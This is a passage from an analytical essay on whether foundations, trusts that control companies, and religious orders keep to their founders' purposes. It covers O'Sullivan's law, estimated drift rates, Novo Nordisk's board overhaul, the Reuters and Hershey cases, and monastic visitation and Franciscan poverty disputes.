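The mechanism is plausible. In the mathematical models of growing groups, majority voting pulls a body towards the centre of its candidate pool, and a foundation that hires from universities and other charities will probably come to resemble them. But this predicts a leftward move only if the pool is to the left of the founder, so a foundation that recruited its staff from oil companies should move to the right.

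The law is also hard to test as O'Sullivan worded it. A foundation that stays conservative can be called "actually right-wing" and therefore exempt, while one that changes may not have been right-wing enough. In *O'Sullivans First Law* (2015), Hayward restated the law for institutions that are not "explicitly right wing" and gave Pew as an example, but noted that its founders had intended it to be explicitly conservative. If so, Pew is a counterexample to the exemption. Hayward also wrote that the left had "captured" Pew, but a change in political priorities doesn't by itself show capture in the sense used here.

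Observers disagree even about which way the Ford Foundation moved. In the late 1960s it became a large funder of civil rights groups, which its conservative critics saw as a move to the left. The Rockefeller Archive Center, in its history of those grants, notes that by far the largest went to two organisations. It connects the grants with what the scholar Megan Ming Francis calls "movement capture", in which funders steer a movement towards aims they find more comfortable. Francis's own example is the NAACP, a civil rights organisation that shifted from campaigning against lynching towards education between the 1920s and the 1940s because of a foundation's money. On this view, a foundation can look more radical for funding a radical cause while making that cause more moderate.

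Some foundations have kept the same politics or moved right. The Lynde and Harry Bradley Foundation in Milwaukee gave mostly to local causes until 1985, when the sale of the Bradley brothers' company multiplied its endowment. Both brothers were dead by then. The trustees hired the head of the conservative John M. Olin Foundation and made the Bradley Foundation a national funder of conservative ideas, which Harry Bradley would very likely have approved of. Among organizations that aren't foundations, the National Rifle Association moved sharply right after 1977 and the Southern Baptist Convention after 1979. Both changes started with votes at a meeting of members or their delegates, and an ordinary foundation has no such meeting.

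Both sides rely on selected examples, and neither gives a count. Capital Research Center holds that people who never knew the founder capture perpetual foundations "with very few exceptions", while Fleishman holds that many of the largest and most admired foundations show no such departure from their founders' purposes. Trustees' political donations would be a poor substitute for a count because they reflect the trustees' current politics, not the foundation's original position. A fair test would include every large foundation created in some period, even those that later closed, and have people who didn't know the foundations' reputations compare each decade's grants with the founding document. It would also have to distinguish foundations that changed their positions from those that only appear to have changed because politics did. Without such a test, O'Sullivan's law remains a reasonable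 hypothesis about recruitment, supported by a few good anecdotes.

### Putting a yearly rate on drift

The interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ ...* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020) gives a rough estimate of how long institutions keep to their original values. Philip Trammell, an economist then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, had taken a "cursory look" at foundations and other institutions of the past thousand years, mostly the past few hundred, that set out to last and had fairly well-defined values. They tended to go about 200 years before he would say that they had drifted. One failure per 200 years is a rate of 0.5% a year, which also includes expropriation, the seizure of a fund's assets.

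If foundations have the same chance r of losing their founders' purposes every year, the share that still keep to them after t years is (1 − r)^t. Over a century, small differences in r lead to large differences in that share.

| Yearly rate | Purpose kept after 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 13% |
| 2% | 36% | 13% | 2% |

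Trammell's figure is very tentative, as he said himself. He had not written up the list of institutions behind it. He left out family trusts, which had done badly, because he thought a large professional fund would be unlike them. Most big American foundations are about a century old or younger, so an average of 200 years must depend heavily on a few much older institutions. Those are easier to find if they survived.

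What counts as failure is also unclear. Trammell thought that the Rockefeller Foundation had stuck to its mission, but that mission is too broad to test. He raised the problem himself with ScotsCare, a charity about 400 years old that helps poor Scots in London. It has kept to its founding purpose, but its founders may have cared about Scots in particular, or they may have been responding to the most visible poverty of their day. Someone coding the Ford, Pew, Barnes and Buck cases could count anywhere from zero to four failures, depending on whether they included family wishes, single deeds, changes that a court approved and changes that a court refused.

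Other writers on long-term giving have offered guesses rather than measurements. The lowest is Trammell's 0.5% a year, which several of them reuse. Another is 2% for a committed donor with a well-designed fund. The most pessimistic is that a charity keeps its founding values for only about a decade after its founders leave, which is equivalent to 10% a year. Surveys of individual donors in the effective altruism movement also suggest losses of around 10% a year, but they followed people for only about five years, and a board can replace a member who loses interest.

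History seems to offer far more data, but it is hard to use. The pseudonymous essayist gwern argued that nearly all past temples, monasteries and endowments were meant to be permanent and that most are gone, which makes a fund lasting centuries look hopeless. Trammell answered that the failures were not independent. Suppose that conquests which wipe out every endowment in a region occur at an average rate of 0.5% a year. The region then has about a 0.7% chance of escaping them for a thousand years. If it contains a billion waqfs (Islamic charitable endowments), one conquest destroys them all, and an observer who treats each waqf as a separate trial will wrongly conclude that the odds of survival are below one in a billion. gwern was not persuaded, and replied that if all the endowments failed, the link between their failures does not change that result.

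Trammell is right that a thousand endowments seized in one conquest provide roughly one observation about conquest. But this also weakens his own estimate, because the institutions it is based on went through many of the same wars and reforms. A seized endowment is also no evidence of whether its trustees would have kept to the founder's purpose, so this history is more about expropriation than drift.

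A fund can lose most of its money without drift or capture. The trustees of Wellington Burt's estate managed his fortune for almost a century with no scandal and only small payouts, but by gwern's calculation its value fell from the equivalent of about $400 million to about $100 million.

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, took another approach in its *Investing to give report* (2020), which gave no yearly rate. The report considered a donor with $1 million who could give now or invest for ten years. It multiplied three factors: the expected financial return, the chance that the money would still go to highly effective causes (which it called "persistence"), and the change in how much good a dollar could do. Persistence mattered least. The report concluded that good design could remove most of the risk, for example by legally requiring the fund to give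 its money to the charitable sector.

That conclusion depends heavily on the ten-year period. Even if funds lost their purpose at a rate of 2% a year, 82% would still have it after a decade. But Founders Pledge was considering a fund that might hold money for 500 years, and at just 0.5% a year, only 8% would keep their purpose that long. The proposed safeguard, a duty to give to charity, is also weaker than it sounds. It stops trustees from keeping the money but not from changing what they fund, as the Ford Foundation's trustees did while still giving to charity.

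The risk that a foundation departs from its founder's purpose probably isn't constant over time. It seems likely to rise when the last people who knew the founder leave, or when the money suddenly becomes much more than the founder planned for, as it did in Marin. A founder choosing rules would find it more useful to know when the risk rises than to have a better estimate of the average.

### Spending everything and closing

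Some founders avoid the problem by setting an end date for their foundations. Julius Rosenwald, who built up the retailer Sears, Roebuck, told his fund's trustees in 1928 to spend all its money within 25 years of his death. He died in 1932, and they finished in 1948, nine years early. The fund is best remembered for helping to build about 5,000 schools for Black children in the rural South.

John M. Olin, a chemicals and munitions manufacturer, made the same choice, partly because of Henry Ford II's resignation. James Piereson, who later ran Olin's foundation, recalled that Olin took it as a warning. If people with other principles could take over at Ford while a family member still sat on the board, they could do the same at his own foundation after he died. Olin told his fellow trustees to spend the assets during their working lives, and the foundation closed in 2005, 23 years after his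 death. Fleishman, who quotes Piereson, is astonished that donors were guided by what he considers a myth. But Olin's reason for spending the money didn't depend on being right about Ford, because his aims were fairly unusual and he could doubt that strangers would share them.

A foundation that closes early has less time to drift. If the chance of losing its purpose is 1% a year, a foundation that lasts 23 years has a 79% chance of keeping its purpose to the end, compared with 37% for one that lasts a century. The real advantage is probably larger, because people who knew the founder do most of the spending in a foundation that closes early. Olin's trustees could also give away far more each year than the 5% typical of perpetual foundations, and Capital Research Center credits the foundation's success partly to this.

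A foundation that spends down its endowment and closes gives up whatever later trustees might have done with the money. Money that earns 5% a year grows more than a hundredfold in a century, and later trustees will know things that the founder could not. Trammell gives the example of a donor two hundred years ago, who could not have paid for malaria nets because nobody knew how the disease spread. In *When Time Isn’t Money*, Michael Klausner argues similarly against forcing foundations to pay out faster. He cites Bill Gates's promise to fund the worldwide distribution of an AIDS vaccine once one exists, even if that uses up his foundation's whole endowment, which is a promise that a closed foundation could not make. Fleishman worries more broadly that a country whose donors all choose to spend down will lose the institutions that start and support new charities over decades.

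Few of the very rich have gone as far as Olin or Rosenwald. The Giving Pledge is a public promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth. Of 22 signers who had died, only the duty-free magnate Chuck Feeney had given away his entire fortune before his death, according to an Institute for Policy Studies count reported in The NonProfit Times' *Nearly All Giving Pledge Dollars Go To Donors’ Private Foundations*. Bill Gates has since committed to donating 99% of his Microsoft stock over 20 years, according to InvestmentNews' *Gates and Buffett’s Giving Pledge is 15 years old*.

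Planned closure works for a body whose task is to spend money. Barnes's trustees could not have closed his foundation without giving up the collection they were there to keep, and trustees who oversee a working company face the same problem for as long as the company exists.

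## Do foundations and trusts that control companies hold them to a purpose?

Foundations and trusts that control companies have generally kept those companies independent and in business. There is much less evidence that they hold the companies to any further purpose, partly because many founders asked for little else. Where the purpose is more specific, such as running a school or protecting a newspaper, the guardians have mostly kept to its wording, but they have sometimes waived a rule meant to protect that purpose or used their position for their own benefit.

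### Owning the votes

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit body that holds a controlling stake in an ordinary company. The founder usually gives it the shares, irrevocably, near the end of a career. The foundation's board then chooses the company's directors, who hire the managers, and the foundation's share of the profits goes to charity or back into the business. The company can still raise money on the stock market if it issues two classes of shares with different voting rights. The foundation behind Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic and Wegovy, owns just over a quarter of the company but has 77% of the votes, so nobody can buy the company without the foundation's consent.

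Foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies, according to *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018). Most of these foundations' boards choose their own members. The Danish regulator can remove a board member only for gross violations, which don't include poor management, and private parties generally can't sue.

The articles of the Novo Nordisk Foundation show how such a board protects itself and its purpose. New members need two-thirds of the votes, and members elected by employees take no part in nominating them. Changing the foundation's objects, or stated purposes, requires a unanimous vote. A single member can therefore block a change, but every non-employee member serves a one-year term and depends on the others for re-election. The first object is to provide "a stable basis for the commercial and research activities" of Novo Nordisk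 and its sister companies, and medical research and other good causes come after it. The board's concern for profits is therefore not enough by itself to show that the foundation has drifted from its purpose.

### Holding a special share

A guardian body can also control one kind of decision while owning almost nothing. When the news agency Reuters went public in 1984, a new body called the Reuters Founders Share Company received a single share that could outvote all the others if anyone tried to take control. No ordinary shareholder could own 15% or more. The new body's task was to protect the Reuters Trust Principles of 1941, the first of which was that Reuters should never pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction. Anthropic's Class T share has a similar form, though its main power is to elect directors.

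Founders give up much less by creating a special share than by giving away the company, but the share also gives the guardians much less power. A majority owner can replace a bad board at any time. The Reuters guardians could stop a takeover, but they couldn't run the newsroom or set its budget.

The Scott Trust wholly owns the publisher of the Guardian. John Scott gave up his family's newspaper business to create the trust in 1936, partly because death duties could have forced a sale. Its purpose is to secure the Guardian's financial and editorial independence in perpetuity. Since 2008 it has been a limited company whose directors can't take dividends.

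| Company | What the guardians hold | Who picks the guardians |
|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | 77% of the votes | Sitting members, though employees elect three of the ten |
| Carlsberg | A majority of the votes | The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters |
| Carl Zeiss | All the shares | Two German states, whose science ministers head the foundation |
| Bosch | About 93% of the votes, held by a partnership | The sitting partners |
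| Thomson Reuters | One special share | Sitting directors, advised by a nomination committee that has included a European human rights judge |
| The Guardian's publisher | All the shares | Sitting directors |
| Hershey | About 80% of the votes | Sitting directors |

A charitable foundation owns about 94% of the capital of Bosch, the engineering company, but has no votes, while the partners who vote have almost no capital. This keeps people who want larger grants from running the company, but the charity also can't discipline the managers.

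### Do these companies last longer?

Companies controlled by foundations do keep to a purpose, but it's hard to tell how much the foundations cause this. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 Danish firms owned by foundations with about 50,000 other limited companies from 2003 to 2012. It estimated that a foundation-owned firm had a 30% chance of lasting beyond 40 years, against 10% for the others.

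Much of that gap could come from selection. Founders often hand over a company when it is about 30 years old, and firms that failed before then never became foundation-owned. Thomsen and colleagues therefore also compared only firms that had reached 30. By age 60, 80% of the ordinary firms had disappeared, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones. This comparison excludes the early failures, but a firm handed over at age 50 had already survived 20 years in which some of the ordinary firms failed. Founders also probably prefer this arrangement for firms they already expect to last. Thomsen and colleagues think such selection is very likely.

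Family firms are a better comparison, since their owners also usually intend to keep them. Foundation-owned firms still had more stable ownership than family firms, but the difference in how often firms closed or merged was too small to distinguish from chance.

Managers also stay longer under foundations. After allowing for their larger number of managers and other differences, foundation-owned firms lost about 0.07 fewer managers a year than other firms. Without these adjustments, they lost more (0.13 a year against 0.07). The adjusted gap disappeared after a loss-making year, which suggests that these foundations weren't simply protecting failing managers. The firms borrowed less, with equity averaging 52% of assets against 42% elsewhere. They scored only slightly higher on an index of long-term behaviour, at 0.48 against 0.46, and among large firms they scored lower on the part that measures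 investment.

Danish studies summarised by Hansmann and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies were about as profitable as others. This may overstate their relative performance, because foreign buyers often took the most profitable ordinary companies off the Danish stock exchange. *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* compared foundation-owned firms with similar family firms and found that the foundation-owned firms performed somewhat worse financially.

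Hansmann and Thomsen's own study is more useful on capture, because it compares 110 foundation-owned companies with each other. In 39% of them, the foundation's board and the company's board overlapped completely, so the directors were overseeing themselves. Companies that shared no more than two directors with their foundation earned 6.4% on their assets, while the rest earned 3.8%. Hansmann and Thomsen warn that this gap is too large for board structure alone to explain. Returns were highest when one or two people sat on both boards and lower when nobody did, perhaps because a completely separate board knows too little about the company. The study also scored each foundation on six features, including separate boards, a separate office and outside shareholders. Scores from 1998 predicted profits in 2003–2008, while profits in 1998 didn't predict later profits or higher scores. This suggests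 that separation helps, though one year's profits are a noisy measure.

Danish savings banks with the same legal form did badly. Seventeen of them became stock companies controlled by foundations after 1988, and only six survived to 2009. They had no admired founder to live up to, and until Parliament changed the law in 2011, most of each foundation's board also had to sit on the bank's board. Banks were especially exposed to the financial crisis, so this is weak evidence about foundations in general, but it shows that the legal form alone doesn't ensure a company's survival.

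Nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, helped fund the research behind the survival study. *Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) disclosed this the year after the study appeared. The Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* (2020) describes a later grant to Thomsen of about DKK 1 million. Research on these owners depends partly on their money, but this is no reason to reject the figures, some of which are unflattering.

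None of these studies measures fidelity to a purpose directly. Survival is good evidence of success if the founder mainly wanted the company to continue, but if the founder wanted the profits to support medical research, it only means that there is still money to spend. Danish industrial foundations gave DKK 18.1 billion to charitable purposes in 2023, according to Invest in Denmark's *Industrial Foundations*, but that total doesn't show whether each foundation funded what its founder intended.

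### Novo Nordisk's foundation replaces the board

In 2025 Novo Nordisk was losing ground in the obesity drug market, and its share price had been falling since mid-2024. According to Nordic Life Science's *Lars Rebien Sørensen joins the board of directors of Novo Nordisk*, the foundation asked for more seats on the company's board and a faster change of chief executive. Mike Doustdar replaced Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen as chief executive, and the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, joined the company's board as an observer.

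The two boards then disagreed about how much the company's board should change. The company's board wanted to add a few people with new skills and keep some continuity, while the foundation wanted a more extensive change, according to a statement by the Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025). The company's chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors left. On 14 November, shareholders elected Sørensen chair at a meeting where the foundation controlled most of the votes. Only two of the five directors elected by shareholders then counted as independent, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*.

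The foundation had good reason to act. Its first object is the company's commercial health, so it would have neglected its purpose by letting the company decline. The worry is that Sørensen was the one who took over. He had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive from 2000 to 2016 and had chaired the foundation since 2018, so a former head of the company was already leading the body that oversaw it when he became the company's chair as well.

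The Novo Nordisk Foundation's principles called for an independent chair at Novo Nordisk and barred anyone from sitting on two boards that were not adjacent in the chain of ownership. The foundation's board, which had written both rules, suspended them in *Novo Group Governance Principles Temporary Exceptions* because it wanted a chair with deep experience. According to the foundation's *FAQ*, its chair is accountable to the foundation's board, and the Danish Business Authority supervises compliance with the law and the articles.

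Other shareholders could do little except complain. Norway's sovereign wealth fund abstained from the vote without giving a reason. The Danish Shareholders' Association asked for an independent chair within 18 months, as Fick and Gronholt-Pedersen reported for Reuters. Sørensen said he planned to stay two or three years and told investors that the foundation didn't want to govern this way in the long run, according to BioSpace's *Novo Foundation replaces pharma's board, revealing deep divisions over leadership*.

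Shareholders re-elected Sørensen and added three directors at the annual meeting in March 2026, as part of a plan to restore an independent majority on the board (Novo Nordisk, 2026). Poul Weihrauch joined as an observer, with his election planned for 2027. But adding independent directors doesn't end either of the foundation's exceptions, because both arise from Sørensen chairing both the company and the foundation.

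The pool of people who run these groups is also small. Jørgensen, the chief executive who left Novo Nordisk in 2025, is to chair the drug company Lundbeck (Jæger, *Tidligere Novo-direktør lander ny post*, 2026). Novo Nordisk's outgoing finance chief will run the foundation that controls Lundbeck (B.T., *Afgående Novo-direktør skal lede Lundbeckfonden*, 2026). Both are qualified and nothing suggests improper favours, but foundations that recruit from one another's companies are likely to see their job much as those companies do.

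### The Reuters trustees waive their first principle

In 2007 the Thomson Corporation, a Canadian information company, offered to buy Reuters. The Thomson family's holding company, Woodbridge, would own about 53% of the combined business. The first trust principle forbade this kind of control by one interest, and the guardians held a special share to prevent it.

The guardians agreed to the merger. Their chair, Pehr Gyllenhammar, explained that "the future of Reuters takes precedence over the principles", because the principles would mean nothing if the agency couldn't survive. In return, Woodbridge promised to support the principles and to vote as the guardians directed on anything the guardians thought threatened those principles. The exemption lasts only while the Thomson family controls Woodbridge. The merger went through in 2008, and the guardians received a similar share in the new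 company, Thomson Reuters.

The decision is defensible if dispersed ownership was only a means to independent and unbiased news. A family that promises not to interfere may protect a newsroom better than many investors demanding cuts. But Gyllenhammar's argument that Reuters needed the deal to survive was weaker than it sounded. Although Reuters had lost heavily in the early 2000s, it was profitable again by 2007. A larger partner was attractive, but it wasn't the only way for the company to survive.

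In the merger, the guardians also accepted a promise in place of a barrier to control. Before it, no shareholder owned enough of Reuters to threaten it. Afterwards, one family had a permanent majority, and the guardians would have to notice interference, agree that it was happening and confront the owner. They have apparently never used the share's extra votes, which could mean that the threat of using them is enough or that the guardians are reluctant to do so.

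### The Scott Trust sells the Observer

In 1993 the Guardian's publisher bought the Observer, a Sunday newspaper founded in 1791. In September 2024 the publisher announced talks to sell the paper to Tortoise Media, a much smaller news company founded by a former editor of the Times. Journalists at both papers objected that Tortoise had been losing money and that the sale would take the Observer away from an owner with an endowment of about £1.3 billion. They went on strike for four days in December, the first strike there in more than 50 years.

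The Scott Trust approved the sale during the dispute, and the sale was complete by April 2025. Tortoise promised £25 million of new investment, and the trust took a 9% stake in Tortoise. The trust argued that the Observer needed an owner who would concentrate on it and build it a separate online business.

The trust's stated purpose is to protect the Guardian, and it doesn't mention the Observer. The trust had read that purpose just as narrowly in 2010, when it sold the Manchester Evening News, whose profits had supported the Guardian for decades. Selling the Observer was therefore not clearly drift, although many of the staff saw it as a betrayal of the trust's values. Journalists who had assumed that the trust protected everything it owned learned that it could sell anything except the Guardian, and they had no vote on the Observer's sale.

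### The Hershey Trust

Milton Hershey, the chocolate manufacturer, and his wife Catherine founded a school for orphan boys in Pennsylvania in 1909, and in 1918 he gave its trust most of his fortune. The school now houses and teaches about 2,000 boys and girls from poor families free of charge. The Hershey Trust Company manages the trust's money. Its directors choose their own successors and also run the school. The school's trust owns the trust company, so the directors' only shareholder is a fund they manage themselves.

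In 2002 the Hershey trust had more than half of its fund in Hershey shares, and its directors put the chocolate company up for sale. Selling would have spread the risk, which trust law generally encourages, and nothing in the founder's deed required them to keep the company. But people in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs. The state attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, persuaded a court to block the sale. The directors then voted 10 to 7 to reject a $12.5 billion offer from Wrigley, and most of the board left within months. The legislature soon gave the attorney general more power to challenge any future sale.

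The enforcer in this case was defending a town, while the trust's main beneficiaries were children in need. Robert Sitkoff and Jonathan Klick estimated in 2008, from movements in the share price, that blocking the sale cost the trust about $850 million. Hansmann and Thomsen reply that Hershey outperformed its industry over the four years around the episode and for decades overall. This is a fair defence of the company's management, but it doesn't settle whether a school should depend so heavily on one company, or whether the directors could have done better with the money Wrigley offered.

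Directors were later accused of serving themselves. In 2006 the trust bought a struggling golf course for about $12 million, far above some appraisals, from a group of investors that included the chocolate company's chief executive. Some directors also collected fees for sitting on the boards of companies the trust controlled, which brought their total pay to several hundred thousand dollars a year. In 2011 Robert Reese, a former president of the trust company, filed a court case accusing the board of misconduct, but he withdrew it a few months later, citing his health.

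The attorney general's office investigated the trust and reached a settlement with it in 2013. The office made no finding that anyone had broken the law, but the settlement limited pay and tightened the rules on conflicts of interest. By 2016 the office was accusing the board of breaking that agreement. In a second settlement, several long-serving directors agreed to leave, and the board agreed to limit service to ten years and to give the attorney general advance notice of new candidates.

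This was partial capture at most. The golf course and the fees were small compared with a multibillion-dollar fund, and the school kept doing what its founder wanted. But the directors' rewards had grown without any outsider approving them, and a first settlement didn't change their habits. The size of the fund, about $17 billion by 2021, may raise a harder question about purpose. The trust has been opening free early-childhood centres, but its wealth still far exceeds what a school of 2,000 children needs.

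The trust still controls the chocolate company, and it turned down approaches from the food company Mondelez in 2016 and 2024. The trust's directors still choose their successors, subject to the 2016 settlement. Former pupils can't take them to court, because Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the school's alumni association had no standing to sue. That leaves the attorney general as the only outsider with a clear right to hold the board to the trust's purpose, and that office's independence isn't guaranteed. LeRoy Zimmerman, who chaired the trust's board when it bought the golf course, was a former attorney general of Pennsylvania.

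## How have religious orders lasted for centuries, and did they stay the same?

The older Catholic orders have lasted because they admit and train new members slowly, inspect one another's houses and can start again in a new house when an old one becomes lax. But they changed over time. Many houses grew rich and relaxed their rules, and the people who restored the original way of life often had to leave to do it.

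### Becoming a monk

Members of a religious order who have taken final vows decide whom to admit, and they or their delegates elect the superior, called an abbot in a monastery. Before final vows, the Vatican's *Code of Canon Law* requires at least twelve months as a novice, followed by three to six years under temporary vows. In a Benedictine abbey, candidates first live with the monks for a few months, and the community has to approve them before they become full members. Only full members can vote on the abbot, later candidates and major business decisions.

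Many people who enter religious life leave before final vows. According to *Religious Life Today*, roughly 31% of the estimated 12,145 people who have entered since 2003 remained through final vows. The eventual share may be higher, since recent entrants have not had time to reach them.

The long training in religious orders selects for commitment, but it also changes what people believe. Novices keep the same hours as the monks and hear readings at meals on the Bible and the history of the house. The mathematical models of self-perpetuating groups leave out this change in belief because they hold each person's opinions fixed. An order can recruit from a society that has moved away from the order's purpose and still produce members who share that purpose. The drawback is insularity, because people who have spent years learning to think alike may dismiss ideas from outside.

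### How long did the abbeys last?

*The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (Rost, Inauen and colleagues, 2008) covers all 133 Benedictine men's abbeys that ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. Their average lifetime was 604 years. The researchers then ignored the years before 1000, when the Benedictines were not yet a distinct movement, and counted an abbey twice if it closed completely and later reopened. This gave 150 foundations with an average lifetime of 463 years.

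| What happened to the foundation | Number | Average lifetime in years |
|---|---|---|
| Still open in 2008 | 25 | 287 so far |
| Closed voluntarily | 6 | 540 |
| Closed by outside forces | 79 | 568 |
| Closed through mismanagement | 20 | 387 |
| Turned into another kind of body | 11 | 313 |
| Lost through a failure of control, such as a hostile takeover | 9 | 325 |

Internal failure therefore ended about a quarter of the abbeys. The table implies roughly 69,000 years of abbey life and 40 internal failures, or a failure rate of about 0.06% a year. Philip Trammell's rough guess for foundations and similar institutions was 0.5%, but he also counted expropriation and loss of values. The table doesn't count loss of values, so an abbey could ignore its rule for a century and still be recorded as a success.

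The eleven conversions are the study's closest measure of drift. Most of these abbeys became collegiate churches, whose clergy could own private property and live more freely. Rost and colleagues attribute the changes largely to the leaders' desire for wealth, although Ellwangen, which converted in 1460, had also suffered plague, fires and rising costs.

Survivorship bias affects the figures even though the study includes closed abbeys. The count starts in the year 1000, so it leaves out 14 abbeys that had already closed, including Staffelsee, which lasted only 72 years. Closures from outside causes also hide internal failures that would have happened later. Most of these closures came in two waves, the Reformation and the state seizures of the early 1800s, and an abbey seized in 1803 might otherwise have gone bankrupt in 1850. Inside and outside causes can also overlap. Weissenohe closed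 during the Reformation, but it was already in debt, undisciplined and short of recruits.

Rost and colleagues credit the abbeys' stability to shared values, careful selection, the monks' votes and regular outside inspection. This is plausible, but all the abbeys had broadly the same system, so they can't be compared with a group that lacked these controls. They also warn that such close communities are prone to groupthink and domination by one person, and that lifelong vows make it hard for unhappy members to leave.

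### Do orders have a natural lifespan?

Raymond Hostie, a Belgian Jesuit, studied whole orders in a 1972 book and concluded that they go through a life cycle. *Ciclo di vita degli istituti religiosi e ciclo di vita delle istituzioni* (Rocca, 2017) summarises the stages. An order takes 10 to 20 years to form and about twice as long to consolidate. It then grows for about a century, stays stable for another century and declines over 50 to 100 years. The whole cycle takes 250 to 350 years.

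The Benedictines, Franciscans, Dominicans and Jesuits have all lasted longer than the typical order in Hostie's cycle. He treated them as exceptions that had transformed themselves, had an exceptional founder or kept going through repeated reforms. The cycle also covers only orders that survived their first years, and many did not. Excluding both the early failures and the longest survivors makes lifespans look more regular than they are.

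More than 370 religious institutes disappeared between 1960 and 2010, many of them less than a century old. Nearly all were of one type, the religious congregation, and Rocca argues from this and their shared timing that they had a common cause. Rocca thinks each type of religious life meets the needs of a period, so an institute founded near the end of that period will have a short life however well it is run. The collapse around the French Revolution fits this explanation better than it fits the idea that institutes have a fixed lifespan. The timeline in NACMS's *Eras and Life Cycles of Religious Life* (2016) puts the number of men in religious life worldwide at 300,000 in 1770 and fewer than 70,000 in 1825.

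Hostie's figures cover orders, while the abbey figures cover individual houses. An order is a collection of houses under one rule, so it can lose most of them and still continue. The famous Benedictine abbey of St Gall closed in 1805, but the Benedictine order survived.

### The rule, the visitor and the chapter

The oldest control is a written rule that every member knows. Benedict's sixth-century Rule lets the monks choose their abbot but gives outsiders an emergency power to overrule them. If the whole community conspires to elect someone who will tolerate its vices, the local bishop, neighbouring abbots or even ordinary Christians nearby must stop it and appoint someone worthy, according to the translation in PALNI's *The Appointment of the Abbot*.

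The Cistercians, a stricter group that left a Benedictine abbey in 1098, made outside correction routine. Their constitution, translated in OSB's *Charta Caritatis*, required each abbot to make a yearly visit to the abbeys his own house had founded, or to send another abbot. The visitor could correct breaches of the rule but could not touch the abbey's property without its consent, and the founding house could not demand money. These limits removed an obvious motive for abusing the visits.

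Every abbot also had to attend a yearly general chapter, a meeting that made rules for the whole order, settled disputes and disciplined its members. If an abbot ignored up to four warnings, an assembly of abbots could remove him. Cîteaux, the first house, had no mother house, so the abbots of its four senior daughter houses inspected it, which meant that every house had an inspector. Those four abbots could also warn Cîteaux's abbot and have the general chapter depose him. The modern Trappist order, OCSO, calls this "intervention from below".

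*Cistercian administration*, from The Cistercians in Yorkshire, describes how a visit worked. The visitor asked about worship, silence, diet, the care of the sick and the abbey's debts, and each monk could speak to him in private. He read his findings to the community and left a written copy, which the monks heard again three times a year. Other orders copied the system, and in 1215 a church council told monasteries without general chapters to start holding them every three years, with Cistercian abbots advising them at first.

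The visits depended on the quality of the visitors. There were complaints of harshness and bribery, and some abbots resented the travel. In 1210 the general chapter reprimanded the abbot of Fountains in Yorkshire, who had sent two monks to inspect Lyse in Norway instead of going himself. The monks were accused of abusing their position. Two years later the chapter accepted that Lyse was too far away and gave the task to a Swedish abbey.

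Visitation continues, and Rost and colleagues suggest that companies could copy it. *How a multiple orientation of control reduces governance failures* (Inauen, Osterloh and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 96 communities in Germany, Austria and Switzerland just before a wave of child abuse revelations in 2010. Where visits focused more on rules and spiritual life than on finances, leaders reported fewer serious breaches, and the community was less likely to appear in the abuse reports.

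The link with fewer breaches is fairly strong, but the link with abuse is weak. Only 14 communities had abuse cases, and the main statistical model used twelve explanatory variables. Much of the abuse was also decades old, while the survey asked about visits in 2009 and 2010. The abuse came to light mostly through former pupils and the press, although Inauen and colleagues assume that many members of these communities had known about it. Franciscan visitors are not allowed to reveal the names of friars if they learn something harmful about them. The promise of secrecy encourages people to talk, but it can also protect an offender. Visitors from the same order may also be reluctant to damage its reputation.

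### Abbots who came for the income

The worst failures of this system began when outsiders started choosing the abbots. From the late Middle Ages, popes and kings often gave abbeys to men who were not monks and did not live there. These "commendatory" abbots collected a large part of the income and left a prior to run the house. In 1516, an agreement with the pope gave the French king the right to nominate most of the country's abbots, and he used abbeys to reward courtiers and their sons. This was capture, since the abbot used the house for his own benefit and the monks could not vote him out.

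The Cistercian charter said that nobody from another order could become an abbot, but in 1635 even the monks of Cîteaux, under heavy pressure, elected Cardinal Richelieu, the king's chief minister. The inspectors and the general chapter had authority over monks but not over a government. Commendatory abbots were much rarer in the German-speaking lands, so the abbeys in the longevity study escaped the problem that did the most damage in France and Italy.

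In the fifteenth century, a group of Italian monasteries led by Santa Giustina in Padua found a defence against outsiders seizing the post of abbot. They stopped electing abbots for life. Instead, a yearly chapter appointed abbots for short terms and could move them between houses, so there was no permanent post to seize. The monks of each house gave up the right to choose their own abbot to keep the choice within the group.

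### What did Francis mean by poverty?

Francis of Assisi left much clearer instructions than most founders of charitable foundations. In his Rule of 1223, he told his friars to own nothing, individually or as a group. In his Testament, written shortly before his death in 1226, he also forbade them to add explanations to the Rule or ask the pope for privileges.

Four years later, Pope Gregory IX, who had been a friend of Francis, ruled that the Testament was not binding and allowed agents to hold money for the friars' needs. In 1245 another pope took formal ownership of the goods the friars used, so they could live in large houses full of books and still say that they owned nothing. Most of the order accepted this, arguing that Francis had also wanted them to preach and that preachers needed training. A minority, known as the Spirituals, answered that friars who lived comfortably were not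 poor, even if someone else formally owned their goods.

Pope John XXII sided with the order's leaders and told the Spirituals to obey. Four who refused were burned at Marseille in 1318. John then turned on the leaders too, giving up most of the papal ownership on which their arrangement depended. In 1323 he declared it heresy to insist that Christ and the apostles had owned nothing. Michael of Cesena, the head of the order, had helped suppress the Spirituals, but he rejected this ruling and fled the papal court in 1328.

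The Spirituals read the text on property more accurately, but the majority reasonably argued that an order of many thousands, with work in the universities, could not live like a dozen wandering preachers. Whether this was drift depends on whether poverty was the order's purpose or a means to preaching, a distinction Francis would probably have rejected. His ban on reinterpretation failed because only the pope could enforce it, and popes cared more about having educated preachers.

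### Reform by leaving

The dispute over poverty led stricter friars, the Observants, to begin living in their own houses in the fourteenth century, and in 1517 the pope split the order in two. Within about a decade, the Capuchins broke away from the Observants, whose way of life they found too comfortable.

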